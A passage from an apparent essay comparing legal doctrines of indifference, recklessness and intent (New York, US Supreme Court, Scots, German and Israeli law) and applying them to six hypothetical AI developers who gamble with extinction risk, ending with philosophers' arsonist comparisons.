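From 2003 the judges retreated. They overturned the conviction of a man who had shot his victim ten times, eight of them as the victim lay on the floor, because the evidence pointed only to an intentional killing. They did the same for a man who had gone to a friend's home and shot him in the chest with a 12-gauge shotgun. The juries had acquitted both men of intentional murder, so the reversals left neither with a murder conviction.

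The judges explained that indifference to whether somebody dies is the opposite of wanting him to die. This is true in the ordinary sense of the word, but the *Model Penal Code*'s drafters treated a purposeful killing as demonstrating indifference to the value of life. Ana, who works to bring about humanity's end, gives people's interests no weight, though she is not indifferent to whether they die. The New York courts used "indifference" to mean having no preference about the outcome, which caused more trouble in later cases.

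### Feingold and the state of mind

In *People v Feingold* (2006), the New York Court of Appeals considered the case of a 52-year-old lawyer who worked as an administrative law judge. In February 2003, he tried to kill himself in his 12th-floor Manhattan apartment. He taped up the door, put out the stove's pilot lights and let the gas run. Then he swallowed tranquilizers and lay down by the oven, expecting to die in his sleep. Several hours later a spark, apparently from the refrigerator, set off an explosion that wrecked his walls and badly damaged neighbouring apartments. He survived, and nobody else was seriously hurt.

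Prosecutors charged Feingold with first-degree reckless endangerment, which has the same elements as murder by depraved indifference except that nobody has to die. It is therefore the closer analogy for a builder whose gamble has not gone wrong. The judge, sitting without a jury, found that Feingold had been extremely reckless, but "because of his focus upon his troubles and himself", not because he lacked regard for others. He said that he would have acquitted Feingold of the first-degree charge if the law had allowed it. Since *Register* made the defendant's attitude irrelevant, the judge convicted him and imposed five years' probation.

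The Court of Appeals, again by four votes to three, overruled *Register* and *Sanchez*. The majority said that phrases such as "utter disregard" and "does not care" can only describe a state of mind. They reasoned that a person cannot commit a crime of depraved indifference without being depravedly indifferent, and the trial judge had found that Feingold was not. They reduced the conviction to second-degree reckless endangerment, a misdemeanor.

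Chief Judge Kaye, who had been in the majority in *Register*, thought this got indifference backwards. In her view, a person in a crowded building who fills his home with gas without a thought for his neighbours is a perfect example of indifference, whether the cause is malice or "total self-absorption". Saying he never thought about them is therefore no defence, because it confirms his indifference. She gave the example of a man who boards an empty train car and derails the train to kill himself, killing passengers in the other cars.

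The majority agreed that the man on the train would be guilty. They also said that another judge or jury might reasonably have found Feingold depravedly indifferent, since they could infer this from the circumstances, like any other state of mind. The disagreement with Kaye was therefore narrower than it looks, and concerned whether the conduct settled the question, as she thought, or was evidence that a judge or jury still had to weigh.

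Kaye's argument has the same structure as Duff's about the bridegroom, and it would apply to Eli. It is weaker for Feingold himself, because Duff would ask whether anything other than not caring explains the oversight. Severe depression is a plausible explanation in Feingold's case, while Eli has no comparable one.

### Lewie and the cost of requiring total unconcern

*Feingold* made it possible to acquit people who had been reckless but not indifferent. The New York Court of Appeals' decision in *People v Lewie* (2011) showed that there might be many such people.

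Alicia Lewie and her baby son, Colbi, lived with Michael Flint, who abused the baby and eventually killed him when he was eight months old. For about six weeks, Lewie repeatedly left Colbi with Flint. Six of her friends and acquaintances testified that she had said she knew, believed or feared that Flint was abusing Colbi, and one testified that she had said Flint had shaken and bitten him. Flint had attacked her too, and she believed that he had killed a cat. According to one witness, she had told Flint to shake a teddy bear instead of Colbi if he got angry. The day before Colbi stopped breathing, she came home to find him with black eyes and a swollen lip. The next morning she falsely told a worried acquaintance that she had taken him to hospital, then went to work, leaving him with Flint again.

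The jury convicted her of manslaughter and first-degree reckless endangerment. The Court of Appeals upheld the manslaughter conviction because she knew of a risk to Colbi's life and disregarded it. The court said that even a small risk that a baby will die of abuse is "substantial and unjustifiable".

But they threw out the endangerment conviction because it required depraved indifference, which they defined as being willing to take a grossly unreasonable risk with somebody's life and not caring how it turns out. The evidence showed that Lewie cared "much too little" about Colbi, not that she did not care at all. Her remark that she was scared of what she would find at home was some of the worst evidence against her on the manslaughter charge, because it proved that she knew about the danger. It helped her here because it also proved that she feared it. The advice about the teddy bear was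 a weak attempt to protect her son. Lying about his injuries did not count against her on this charge, since covering up a crime does not prove indifference to it.

Later defendants benefited in similar ways. In *People v Maldonado* (2014), heard by the New York Court of Appeals, a driver fleeing the police drove on the wrong side of the road and killed somebody. Alexi's *What is the test for a jury to find a defendant depraved* quotes the judges' reasoning that he did so partly to get round other vehicles, and that consciously avoiding a risk is "the antithesis of a complete disregard for the safety of others". In a 2015 case about a man who exposed a partner to HIV, the same court cited *Lewie* and found no evidence that he was utterly indifferent to his victim's fate. The category that remains is small, and the *Maldonado* court described it as conduct at least as reprehensible as intentional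 murder.

Some convictions do survive appeal. Law and Religion Forum's *The Look of Depraved Heart Murder* (2013) discusses a case in which the judges upheld a conviction for depraved indifference murder over a child's death and distinguished *Lewie*. In another case they upheld the convictions of three intoxicated drivers. Lexplug's summary of that decision, *People v. Heidgen*, reports Judge Read's protest that the majority had in effect brought back *Register*. This problem is predictable because jurors have to rely mainly on what the defendant did, and a very dangerous act is often the best evidence of indifference they have.

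In New York, Ben's case would depend on which part of *Lewie* a court emphasized. He would rather nobody died, so he cares how the risk turns out, and a court that took the definition literally would not find him indifferent. But the judges relied on what Lewie had said and done, and Ben has done nothing comparable. He has not warned anyone, shown any fear, or spent anything on the precaution, whereas the driver in *Maldonado* at least swerved. If merely preferring that people survive is enough to avoid indifference, almost nobody who risks other people's lives is indifferent, because very few people have no preference about whether strangers die. Practical indifference avoids this result because it depends on how much weight a person gives the danger when he acts.

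### Tison v. Arizona

The U.S. Supreme Court compared indifference directly with intent to kill in *Tison v. Arizona* (1987). Gary Tison was serving a life sentence for killing a guard in an earlier escape. In July 1978 his three sons smuggled guns into the prison and freed him and another convicted murderer. When their car broke down in the desert, they flagged down a passing family of four, including a two-year-old boy, and took them captive. John Lyons, the father, begged for his life and asked for water. Gary Tison sent his sons to fetch some, and then he and the other escaped prisoner shot all four captives. One son died in a later shootout with the police. The surviving sons, Ricky and Raymond, said the shooting had surprised them, but they had driven away with the killers.

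Arizona sentenced both brothers to death. The Supreme Court ruled in another case that a state could not execute a getaway driver who had neither killed nor intended to kill. Five years later, in the brothers' case, it held by five votes to four that a state may execute an accomplice who took a major part in the crime and showed reckless indifference to human life. It sent the case back to the Arizona courts to decide whether the brothers met that standard.

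Justice O'Connor argued for the majority that intent to kill is a poor guide to who the worst murderers are. Some people who intend to kill have an excuse or were provoked, while a torturer may not care whether his victim lives, and a robber may shoot someone with utter indifference to whether the shot kills. She wrote that such indifference "may be every bit as shocking to the moral sense" as an intent to kill.

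The torturer and the robber make a strong case that indifference can be as bad as intent, but the majority drew a broader rule from them. It held that reckless disregard for life is "implicit in" knowingly taking part in a crime that carries a grave risk of death. A person could meet that description and still care about the victims. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the brothers had agreed to help only after their father promised that nobody would get hurt, and that they were fetching water for the family just before the shots. Raymond had admitted that he was prepared to kill in a very close life-or-death situation, but the brothers' conduct is still poor evidence that they did not care whether the family lived. As in *Register*, the court accepted knowingly taking a grave risk in place of indifference.

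Brennan also objected that the majority's examples were intentional killings done without reflection, and so did not show that unintended killings could be as bad. More generally, he argued that a person who is indifferent to a possible death "has not chosen to kill", and so is to blame to a different degree from someone who has. This argument applies orthodox subjectivism to the death penalty. It shows that the choices differ, but it does not explain why choosing to kill must always be worse than choosing to ignore whether one kills.

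In a manuscript on criminal law, Antill (2025) goes further than the majority, arguing that many purposeful killers deserve less liability than some reckless or negligent ones. Antill compares callous killers who do not aim at death with reluctant killers who do. One example of unintended killing in the manuscript is police officer Derek Chauvin's killing of George Floyd.

*Tison* is good authority for the limited claim that indifference can be bad enough to make a person eligible for the same punishment as an intentional killer. The majority did not say that indifference and intent are always equal, and acknowledged a deep tradition of punishing more purposeful crimes more severely.

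### Scots wicked recklessness

Scots law has never defined murder by intent alone. A killer is guilty of murder if he wickedly intends to kill or shows wicked recklessness as to whether the victim lives or dies, and the sentence is life imprisonment either way. The classic formula, from a textbook by the judge J. H. A. Macdonald, is recklessness that implies "a disposition depraved enough to be regardless of consequences". The court convicted Miller under this rule in *Miller and Denovan*.

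The word "wicked" encourages jurors to condemn the killer's attitude, but judges have since limited when that attitude can make a killing murder. In *HM Advocate v Purcell* (2007), a driver had sped through a pedestrian crossing and killed a boy. The High Court held that this could be culpable homicide, the Scots equivalent of manslaughter, but not murder, because murder needs a wilful act intended to cause physical injury. Four years later, in *Petto v HM Advocate*, the court accepted a murder conviction for a man who had set fire to a tenement flat to hide another killing. The fire killed a neighbour he had not been trying to hurt.

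The requirement in *Purcell* makes it safer to infer indifference. A man who beats somebody on the head with a piece of wood has shown what he thinks of that person's welfare, while a speeding driver may have been thinking about something else. But the requirement excludes people who show equal disregard without attacking anyone. Ben does not intend to injure anybody, so under the reasoning in *Purcell* he would not be guilty of murder, however little he cared.

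### German dolus eventualis

German law puts the dividing line elsewhere, between intentional and negligent killing, which the German Criminal Code punishes as different crimes with no category of recklessness between them. The Code does not define intent, so the courts have done so. The lowest form they recognize is *dolus eventualis*. A person acts with it if he sees a more than remote possibility that his conduct will cause a death and either approves of that result or reconciles himself to it for the sake of his goal. If he sees the same possibility but seriously trusts, rather than vaguely hopes, that the death will not happen, he is only consciously negligent.

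An intentional killing normally carries at least five years in prison, or life if it counts as murder, while a negligent killing carries at most five years.

The leading case is a 1955 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about two men who wanted to rob an acquaintance. They considered strangling him with a leather belt until he passed out, but decided to use a sandbag instead because the belt might kill him. When the sandbag burst during the attack, they used the belt, and he died. The court upheld their murder convictions. The men would have preferred him to live, but once the safer method failed, they used the one they knew might kill him. The judges held that a person can approve of a death in the legal sense even if he finds it unwelcome.

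A New York court after *Lewie* might treat the sandbag as evidence that the robbers cared whether their victim lived. Under the German test, the sandbag ultimately made no difference, because the result depended on what the robbers were prepared to accept when they reached for the belt.

German courts treat indifference as one way of accepting a result, so a person who recognizes that someone else may die and does not care has accepted the death. The criminal law scholar Karl Engisch proposed making indifference itself the test, but the courts have kept to acceptance, which also covers people who are sorry about the harm and go ahead anyway.

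The line between conditional intent and conscious negligence is hard to apply to people who take risks without attacking anyone. In 2016 two men raced through central Berlin at night, running red lights, and one of them hit a car and killed its driver. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the first murder convictions, partly because the trial court had not properly considered the danger to the racers themselves, which can suggest that they trusted nothing would happen. After a retrial, the Federal Court of Justice upheld the murder conviction of the man who had hit the car. An AI builder who expects that a catastrophe would kill him too could make the same argument.

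Ben falls close to the line. He does not want anyone to die, but hope alone would not be a defence. He would have to say that he seriously trusted in a good outcome, and a 95% chance of one gives him some grounds for that. But he would have gone ahead at worse odds too, which weakens this defence. Acceptance is also a doubtful way to separate him from Cho. She has thought about the remaining 4% and decided that the work is worth it, which sounds more like reconciling herself to the result than anything Ben has done.

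### Israel's definition of indifference

Israel's Penal Law is unusual in defining indifference. Under section 20, a person who is aware that his conduct may cause a result acts with intention if he aims to cause it, with indifference if he is unconcerned about the possibility of causing it, and with rashness if he takes an unreasonable risk of causing it while hoping to prevent it. The statute classes indifference and rashness as forms of recklessness, which the *Model Penal Code* treats as a single category.

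For a long time the division had little effect on the definition of murder, which generally required premeditation. Killing with indifference and killing rashly were both manslaughter, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Since a reform took effect in 2019, section 300 has treated causing a death "intentionally or with indifference" as murder, with a maximum sentence of life. Killing through rashness is a separate offence with a maximum of 12 years. Section 301A, which covers murder in aggravated circumstances and carries a mandatory life sentence, also applies to both intention and indifference.

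The Israeli legislature has defined its most serious homicide offences to include indifferent as well as intentional killing. An indifferent killer can receive the same sentence as an intentional one, though for the basic offence a judge may still treat the intentional killer as worse.

This scheme separates Ben from Cho better than the others. Cho has paid to reduce the danger and hopes to prevent the disaster, so if people died her fault would be rashness. Ben also hopes that nobody will die, but he is doing nothing to prevent it, so it would be a stretch to say he hopes to succeed. His conduct looks like indifference. The maximum sentence would be 12 years for Cho and life for Ben. Ben could meet the definition of indifference even though he prefers that nobody die, but a lenient judge could read "unconcerned" as requiring him to have no preference, as the New York judges did.

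Eli fits neither definition, because indifference and rashness both require awareness that the result is possible. If his system killed people, he would face at most the offence of causing death by negligence, which is punishable by three years in prison.

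## Telling an indifferent builder from a reluctant, mistaken or willing one

Any legal definition of indifference still has to be applied to particular people. New York judges at first looked only at the size of the risk, and later came close to treating any sign of worry as proof of care. We can avoid both mistakes by examining the evidence about a builder in four steps. First, we establish what he believed about the danger. Second, we ask what he would have given up to reduce it. Third, if he saw no danger, we ask why he missed it. Fourth, we set aside any attitude that made no difference to what he did.

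### What the builder believed

We first need to know what the builder believed when he made the decision, because refusing to pay for a precaution shows a different attitude in Ben, who knows about the 5% chance, than in Dev, who thinks there is no chance. The builder's public statements are some evidence, but he may have had reasons to exaggerate the danger or play it down. His actions are usually better evidence. A builder who tells customers that his system is safe, and then asks his lawyers who would have to pay if it killed people, probably does not think it is safe.

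A vague sense of danger is not enough to make someone reckless. Simons points out that most drivers know that a phone call or an angry passenger could distract them and make an accident more likely. If that counted as awareness of the risk, almost every careless driver would be reckless. Someone who drives 700,000 miles over a lifetime can also be nearly sure of having at least one accident that damages another person's property, however well he drives, but Simons does not think he is guilty of knowingly destroying it. So a builder who accepts that any new technology will probably kill somebody has not yet recognized the danger of his own system. Ben has recognized it, because his 5% is the chance of one particular disaster that he could make less likely.

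Some people don't know about a danger because they have taken care not to find out. In one of Simons's examples, a man accepts $200 to carry a locked box to another city for someone he knows is a marijuana dealer. He has the key but never looks inside. Many courts would treat him as if he knew what the box contained. In another, a woman is about to burn down her own house for the insurance money while someone is asleep in it. She switches off the video feed that would show her that the sleeper will very likely die, because she does not want to know. Simons suggests that she may deserve as harsh a punishment as if she had known. A builder who cancels a safety test because he suspects it will bring bad news is in much the same position, but Eli is not, because he never suspected anything.

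Believing that there is no risk is also easy to confuse with believing that one has dealt with most of it. Duff discusses Shimmen, a martial artist who aimed a kick close to a shop window to impress his friends. Shimmen thought he had removed as much of the risk as possible by aiming to miss by two inches instead of two millimetres, but he broke the window. Duff considers him reckless because he knew that some risk remained and showing off did not justify even a slight one. A builder who says that his safety team has done all it can is like Shimmen rather than Dev.

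### What the builder would give up

Ben's precaution would cut the chance of everyone's death from 5% to 4%. With about 8.3 billion people alive, that would prevent 83 million expected deaths (1% of 8.3 billion). The precaution costs $1 billion, or about $12 per expected death prevented. A builder who accepts these figures and still keeps the money is acting as if each life were worth less than about $12.

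US government agencies use a much higher figure, the value of a statistical life, to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, a figure it reached by updating its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for inflation and incomes. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, reports a central estimate of $14.1 million for the health department. Both are more than a million times Ben's figure.

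The comparison needs some care, because the official figure of $14 million represents what people are willing to pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission explains in the Federal Register (2026). It is not what the government would pay to rescue somebody. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a measure expected to save one of them within the year. Together they would pay $10 million for one statistical life, which the agency says is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

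We also can't simply multiply the official figure by the number of lives. Eighty-three million lives at $14.2 million each come to about $1.2 quadrillion, several times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. Comparing the cost per person is safer. Each person in the EPA's example pays $100 to cut his risk of death by one in 100,000. Ben's precaution would cut everybody's risk by one in 100, a thousand times as much, for 12 cents a head.

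Officials have recently disagreed about parts of the method. In February 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its guidance that analysts should try valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, partly because it thought the evidence was too limited. The judgement of Ben would be the same under either valuation. A month earlier, the EPA had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of a rule about emissions from gas turbines. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency said that its old method had suggested more certainty than the evidence justified, and that it would still count the reductions in emissions. The *New York Times* accused it in a headline of valuing human life at zero dollars.

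That accusation is a useful warning, because a person who won't put a price on something may still give it weight. Ben never put a price on a life either. The $12 figure is the most he could have valued each life at if he had done the sum and acted on it. It counts against him because nothing else he did suggests that the danger mattered to him.

Ben could hardly explain his decision by saying he doubted the precaution would work as well as promised. Even if it did only a hundredth as much good, it would prevent 830,000 expected deaths at about $1,200 each, which is still very cheap. At the Department of Transportation's figure, $1 billion is worth spending to prevent about 70 expected deaths, or to cut the chance of extinction by roughly one in 120 million. Nobody can estimate such a tiny difference, and a builder who refused to pay for one would not have shown indifference. But cutting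 the chance from 5% to 4% is a large difference. A better use for the money is not a promising explanation either. If the $1 billion would otherwise have saved lives at $1,000 each, it would have saved a million people, far fewer than the 83 million expected deaths the precaution would prevent if it worked as promised.

We can learn more about a person from how much she would have to give up to avoid endangering others than from the size of the danger. Simons describes an arsonist who wants the insurance money on her house and thinks there is a 5% chance that the person asleep inside will die. She could remove the risk by waiting an hour for the sleeper to leave, but she doesn't want to wait. Another arsonist creates the same 5% risk, but has to start the fire now or lose her chance to destroy the house. Simons thinks the first is worse, because she endangers a life to avoid a minor inconvenience.

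By the same reasoning, Cho's payment shows only that she values a life at $12 or more, while Ben's refusal to pay that much shows that he values one at less. We would learn more from whether she would also pay $10 billion, or about $120 per life, for a second precaution that cut the chance from 4% to 3%. We would also learn more from her reasons for going ahead at all when a 4% chance remains. Her payment does show that she gave the danger some weight, which distinguishes her from Ben but does not clear her of blame.

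### Why the builder missed the danger

Dev and Eli did not pay for the precaution either, but we can't infer from this how much they care, since nobody pays to reduce a risk they don't see. For such cases, Duff would have jurors ask how somebody who acted like this could have missed the risk, unless it was because he did not care about it. They should answer from "what he did, what he said, and all the circumstances of the case", a phrase Duff takes from the English murder case *Moloney*.

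Duff applies the question to Lawrence, a motorcyclist who killed a pedestrian on a busy street with a 30 mph limit. The prosecution said he was riding at 60 to 80 mph, and the defence said 30 to 40. Duff thinks that if Lawrence knew he was doing 60, only utter indifference to other people's safety could explain his speed, so it does not matter whether he was thinking about pedestrians. A driver who has a sudden shock or a momentary lapse can miss an equally obvious danger without being indifferent. Builders can rarely blame a momentary lapse, because their work takes months or years.

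What Eli did check helps show whether he was indifferent or just careless. If he asked about lawsuits, power cuts and competitors, but never about whether the system could hurt anyone, general carelessness is a poor explanation. If he checked nothing, not even his own savings, he is more like Faulkner, the sailor who lit a match in the spirit room. As with Faulkner, the fact that the disaster would kill him too counts in Eli's favour, but only weakly, because many people who would hate to die neglect dangers to themselves.

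Dev has a definite belief, so we need to know how he formed it. He may have read the warnings, paid critics to test the system, and found their arguments unconvincing. Or he may have taken the word of colleagues who will profit from the launch, and ignored written objections from his own safety staff. Duff would liken the second case to *Morgan*, in which men took a husband's word about his wife's consent. It also matters whether Dev demands as much evidence for good news as for bad.

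### Attitudes that changed nothing

A builder may also have feelings about the danger that did not affect his conduct. Simons argues that the criminal law should consider an attitude only if it influenced whether or how the person acted. He applies this to remorse, hope and cruelty.

Remorse comes too late to influence the act, so Simons gives it no weight in the Russian roulette case. He allows that it might reduce the sentence a little, because the killer has accepted responsibility and an apology may comfort the victim's family. A builder who apologizes after a narrow escape may also deserve some credit for apologizing, but he was just as indifferent before the escape.

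A hope that a person holds while acting may not affect what he does. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person can be guilty of purposely receiving stolen property because he hopes it is stolen. In Simons's example, Jones buys something she is almost certain is not stolen. She hopes it is, because that would impress her radical friends, but the hope affects neither her decision to buy nor the price she pays. Simons sees no reason to punish her for the hope. He says the same of a reckless driver who happens to hope a pedestrian will die, unless the hope makes him swerve closer. A hope that nobody will get hurt doesn't count in a person's favor either if it has no effect on what he does. In judging their conduct, we can therefore ignore both Ben's preference that nobody should die and Fay's hope that humanity will be replaced.

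Cruelty is more complicated because it can be a motive. A man who kills brutally to enjoy the victim's pain acts from cruelty, and Simons does not object to punishing him more for it. Simons compares a killer who is merely surprised to find he enjoys the pain with someone who enjoys watching a video of a violent attack, whose attitude is cruel but who has committed no crime.

The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch (2017), in *Who Cares What You Think?*, argues that it is not enough for an attitude to play some part in causing the act. He adapts an old example in which Dennis and Charlie both intend to kill their uncles and go for a drive to think about when to do it. Dennis sees his uncle in the street and shoots him. Charlie, lost in thought, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. His intention to kill is part of why he was on the road, but he killed his uncle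 negligently and is not a murderer. Similarly, if Fay chose a career in AI years ago because she welcomed the idea of replacement, and now does the job for the salary, her hope would help explain why she is in a position to refuse the precaution, but not why she refuses it.

Sarch's argument is about criminal culpability, and he accepts that moral blame extends beyond it. His example is Ted, who wants to bomb a mosque and holds back only because a CIA agent pays him $10,000. Sarch thinks Ted is highly blameworthy, although he has committed no crime. So we can blame Fay for her hope, but as a fault of attitude, separate from her refusal to pay.

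Ted's case also shows that what a builder would have done in other circumstances is useful only as evidence of how he made the decision he actually faced. If the precaution were free, Fay would have no ordinary reason to refuse it, and her hope might decide her choice. But nobody has offered her a free precaution, and blaming her for refusing one would be like punishing Ted for a bombing that never happened.

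Simons has compiled a list of features that courts should consider, and often do, when they decide whether a reckless killing shows extreme indifference:

- whether the person meant to expose somebody to the risk, for example by driving at a victim to scare him;
- whether sadism, financial gain or some other especially bad motive moved him;
- whether anger, racism or another culpable emotion contributed to what he did;
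- whether the risk arose from his decision to take part in something immoral or illegal;
- whether he created several risks in a short time;
- in his favour, whether he tried to avoid or reduce the risk.

The last two are probably the most useful for judging builders. A builder who refuses to pay for one precaution may have misjudged it, but that is harder to believe of a builder who refuses every precaution proposed. Financial gain is weaker evidence, because almost everyone in paid work acts partly for money. Sarch notes that the law usually ignores motives when deciding which crime someone has committed, though they can still affect how much moral blame the person deserves, as they do for Kelly's two thieves.

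### The six builders

| Builder | What they believed | What they gave up to lower the risk | Why they missed it | Which attitudes count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | Nothing, and she would refuse a free precaution | Does not apply | Her wish for replacement, because it is why she does the work | Willing. She acts with purpose |
| Ben | 5% | Nothing, at a price of about $12 per life | Does not apply | Not his preference that nobody should die | Indifferent |
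| Cho | 5%, then 4% | $1 billion | Does not apply | Her regret, as far as it led her to pay | Reluctant, though possibly still to blame for going ahead |
| Dev | No risk | Nothing, which shows little | Depends on how he formed his belief | His sincerity, which does not settle the matter | Mistaken, and indifferent only if not caring explains the mistake |
| Eli | Never asked | Nothing, which shows little | He did not care enough to ask | His lack of interest in other people's safety | Indifferent |
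| Fay | 5% | Nothing, at a price of about $12 per life | Does not apply | Not her hope, in judging the refusal | Indifferent in the same way as Ben, and separately to blame for the hope |

Ana, Ben and Fay are hard to tell apart, because all three know the figure and none of them orders the precaution. We know their reasons only because the characters are invented. With real people, the best evidence would be what they did when ordinary reasons favored the precaution. If it turned out to save money, Ben would order it, while Ana would look for another excuse. The $12 figure doesn't measure Ana's concern for human life, since she would refuse at any price.

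### Where the procedure goes wrong

People often judge attitudes by tone. Simons mentions Robert Alton Harris, who killed two teenagers while stealing their car to use in a bank robbery, and then ate their unfinished lunch. Simons thinks people are right to be appalled by the lunch, but treats it as a separate fault from the killing. He also doubts that we should judge an act by the person's past character. A man who was cold and mean for years before he killed somebody is not obviously more culpable for the killing than a kind man who killed in a fit of temper. A builder who shrugs when somebody mentions extinction may be paying for every precaution, and may have talked about the danger so often that it no longer frightens him. Judging by tone would be unfair to him, and would favour a builder who speaks movingly about the danger but spends nothing on it.

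Hindsight usually makes the accused look worse, because a risk seems more obvious after an accident. With the risk of extinction, it mostly makes him look better. Nobody would be left to judge a builder whose system killed everyone, so people can look back only on gambles that did not end in extinction, and they may conclude that the danger was never real. A smaller disaster could still make a builder look worse than he was. Anyone judging him can avoid both errors by relying on what he had read, written and heard before he decided.

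Safety spending can also mislead people, because large sums sound impressive. A company with revenue of $50 billion that spends $100 million on safety is giving up the same share of its income as a person who earns $50,000 and donates $100. The spending is even weaker evidence of concern if the law requires it or if it makes the product easier to sell. The New York driver who swerved around other vehicles while fleeing the police protected his escape as well as the people in them. Counting such precautions as evidence of concern favours the accused. A cheap precaution may save just as many lives as an expensive one, but choosing it is weaker evidence of how much the builder cares.

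People sometimes mistake an unusual moral opinion for indifference. A builder might think that faster progress in medicine would save more lives than the precaution would, or that AI systems could matter as much as people do. His critics may wrongly conclude that he cares nothing for human life, when he gave it great weight but gave something else more. One way to check is to ask whether a higher risk or a cheaper precaution would change his decision. If he would stop at a 20% risk, or pay for the precaution at a lower price, the lives at stake are affecting his decision. If no risk and no price would change his mind, he is giving those lives no weight, whatever theory he holds. This test doesn't settle whether a sincere moral opinion excuses him.

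When the evidence fits both a worse and a better explanation, there is a good case for choosing the better one. Sarch describes a "principle of lenity" proposed by the legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe, under which we assume that a defendant differs from a law-abiding person as little as his behaviour allows. This matters for Dev and Eli, since a builder could fail to see danger for many innocent reasons. It helps Ben much less, since he knew the figure and had the authority to act on it. Sarch points out that lenity does not replace the need to set aside attitudes that did not shape the act. If Charlie confessed in court that he had been planning to kill his uncle, there would be no doubt to resolve in his favour, but he would still have killed his uncle only by negligence.

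Giving builders the benefit of the doubt also favors those who keep their estimates of the risk to themselves, because a written estimate gives critics the evidence they need to accuse a builder. Treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge only partly corrects this, because it is also hard to prove that someone chose not to find out.

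## Comparing indifference with intent when one life is at stake

Of the six builders, Ben is indifferent to humanity's end and Ana intends it, but this doesn't settle which of them deserves more blame. Most writers who compare indifference with intent use cases with a single victim, or with the same number of victims on each side, so that the size of the harm can't decide the matter. The builders' choice can also be reduced to one life. Suppose a machine has a 5% chance of killing a stranger, and the person running it can cut the chance to 4% for 12 cents, which is Ben's $1 billion divided by the number of people alive. Here Ben knows the odds and keeps his 12 cents, while Ana runs the machine because she wants the stranger dead.

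Most people would probably say at once that Ana is worse, which matches the usual legal ranking. In some cases, though, not caring about a death seems worse than setting out to cause one.

### Two arsonists

Claire Finkelstein's *The Irrelevance of the Intended to Prima Facie Culpability* (1996) compares two women who each burn down their own house with someone asleep inside. One sets the fire to kill the sleeper and collect on his life insurance. The other wants to claim on her house insurance. She knows that the sleeper will certainly die if she starts the fire now and that he will have left if she waits an hour, but she doesn't wait.

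The *Model Penal Code* ranks the life-insurance arsonist's state of mind as more culpable because the life-insurance arsonist acts with purpose and the impatient arsonist acts with knowledge. Yet the impatient arsonist seems worse. Finkelstein's explanation is that the life-insurance arsonist may still value human life quite highly and deeply regret the killing, because she could not get her money without a death. The impatient arsonist "would rather kill than suffer a minor inconvenience", and nobody could plausibly say that she values life highly.

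Gregory Antill, in *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law*, adapts a calculation from accident law for this kind of inference. Suppose a person expects a benefit B from an act that she thinks has a probability P of killing somebody, and she gives that person's life a weight L in her decision. She goes ahead only if B is greater than P × L, so L is at most B ÷ P. If the life-insurance arsonist stands to gain $10,000 and is sure that the fire will kill the sleeper, she gave the sleeper's life a weight of at most $10,000. If avoiding an hour's wait was worth $50 to the impatient arsonist, she gave the life a weight of at most $50.

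These figures are upper limits on how much each person cared about the victim. The life-insurance arsonist might have killed for $20 if that had been all the policy paid. The comparison therefore shows only that someone who kills on purpose may have cared more about the victim than someone who didn't aim at the death.

### Changing one detail at a time

Simons agrees that the impatient arsonist is more culpable, but he thinks acting with purpose is worse than acting with knowledge when everything else is the same. He points out that Finkelstein's pair differs in many other ways, and he adds more arsonist cases to separate those differences.

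| Arsonist | What she wants | Risk to the sleeper, as she sees it | Could she avoid it by waiting an hour? | What she intends for the sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-insurance | The sleeper's life insurance | Death, which she is trying to cause | No | Death |
| Impatient | The house insurance | Certain death | Yes | Nothing |
| One-chance | The house insurance | Certain death | No | Nothing |
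| Gambling | The house insurance | 5% | Yes | Nothing |
| Frightening | The house insurance, and the pleasure of terrifying the sleeper | 5% | Yes | Fear and danger, but not death |

The one-chance arsonist must burn the house now or lose the opportunity. Simons judges her less culpable than the impatient arsonist, although both are certain that the sleeper will die and both want the same money. The only difference is that the impatient arsonist could easily have avoided the death by waiting an hour. She valued the sleeper's life less than the money and also less than an hour of her time, which even she would admit was a trivial interest.

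Simons then compares the one-chance arsonist with the life-insurance arsonist, supposing that both regret the death. Both want insurance money, have no other way to get it, and expect the sleeper to die. The only difference is that the life-insurance arsonist's plan requires the sleeper's death, which makes this the cleanest comparison of the set. Simons thinks her intent makes her more to blame.

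The gambling arsonist, like the impatient arsonist, refuses to wait an hour, but she thinks the sleeper has only a 5% chance of dying, and Simons considers her less culpable for that reason. If the hour is again worth $50, Antill's arithmetic implies that she valued the life at no more than $1,000 ($50 ÷ 0.05). Ignoring a small risk is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than ignoring a certain death. Some people who ignore a 5% risk would stop if they knew that the victim would die.

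The frightening arsonist takes the same 5% risk and also refuses to wait, but she sets the fire in the part of the house where it is most likely to terrify the sleeper. Simons considers her more blameworthy than the gambling arsonist because she endangers the sleeper on purpose. The variation does not isolate purpose as well as he suggests, since she also takes malicious pleasure in the sleeper's fear, and some of the extra blame may be for that malice.

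Motive matters a great deal in another of Simons's comparisons, which involves more deaths but the same number on each side. He adapts a pair of bomber pilots often used to discuss the doctrine of double effect, the principle that an intended harm is harder to justify than the same harm foreseen as a side effect. In his version, an enemy is about to destroy a village of 1,000 people. A strategic bomber prevents this by immediately attacking the enemy's camp, knowing that 200 civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber prevents it by deliberately killing 200 civilians to frighten the enemy into giving up. Simons supposes that 200 deaths are just enough to make the strategic bomber's attack wrong, and still thinks the terror bomber is more culpable.

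Simons then adds a pilot who resembles the impatient arsonist. His bombing kills 200 children at a school beside the camp. They would have left in an hour, and the enemy will not attack for two, so the pilot could wait without reducing his chance of success. He bombs immediately because he wants to see more of the World Cup final. Simons considers him clearly worse than the strategic bomber who had no time to wait. But he does not find him worse than the terror bomber, partly because he thinks killing people to terrorize a population is an especially evil motive. Apparently, an indifferent killer can be more blameworthy than one who kills for an ordinary motive such as money, but less easily more blameworthy than one whose purpose is itself vicious.

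### Why one scale misleads

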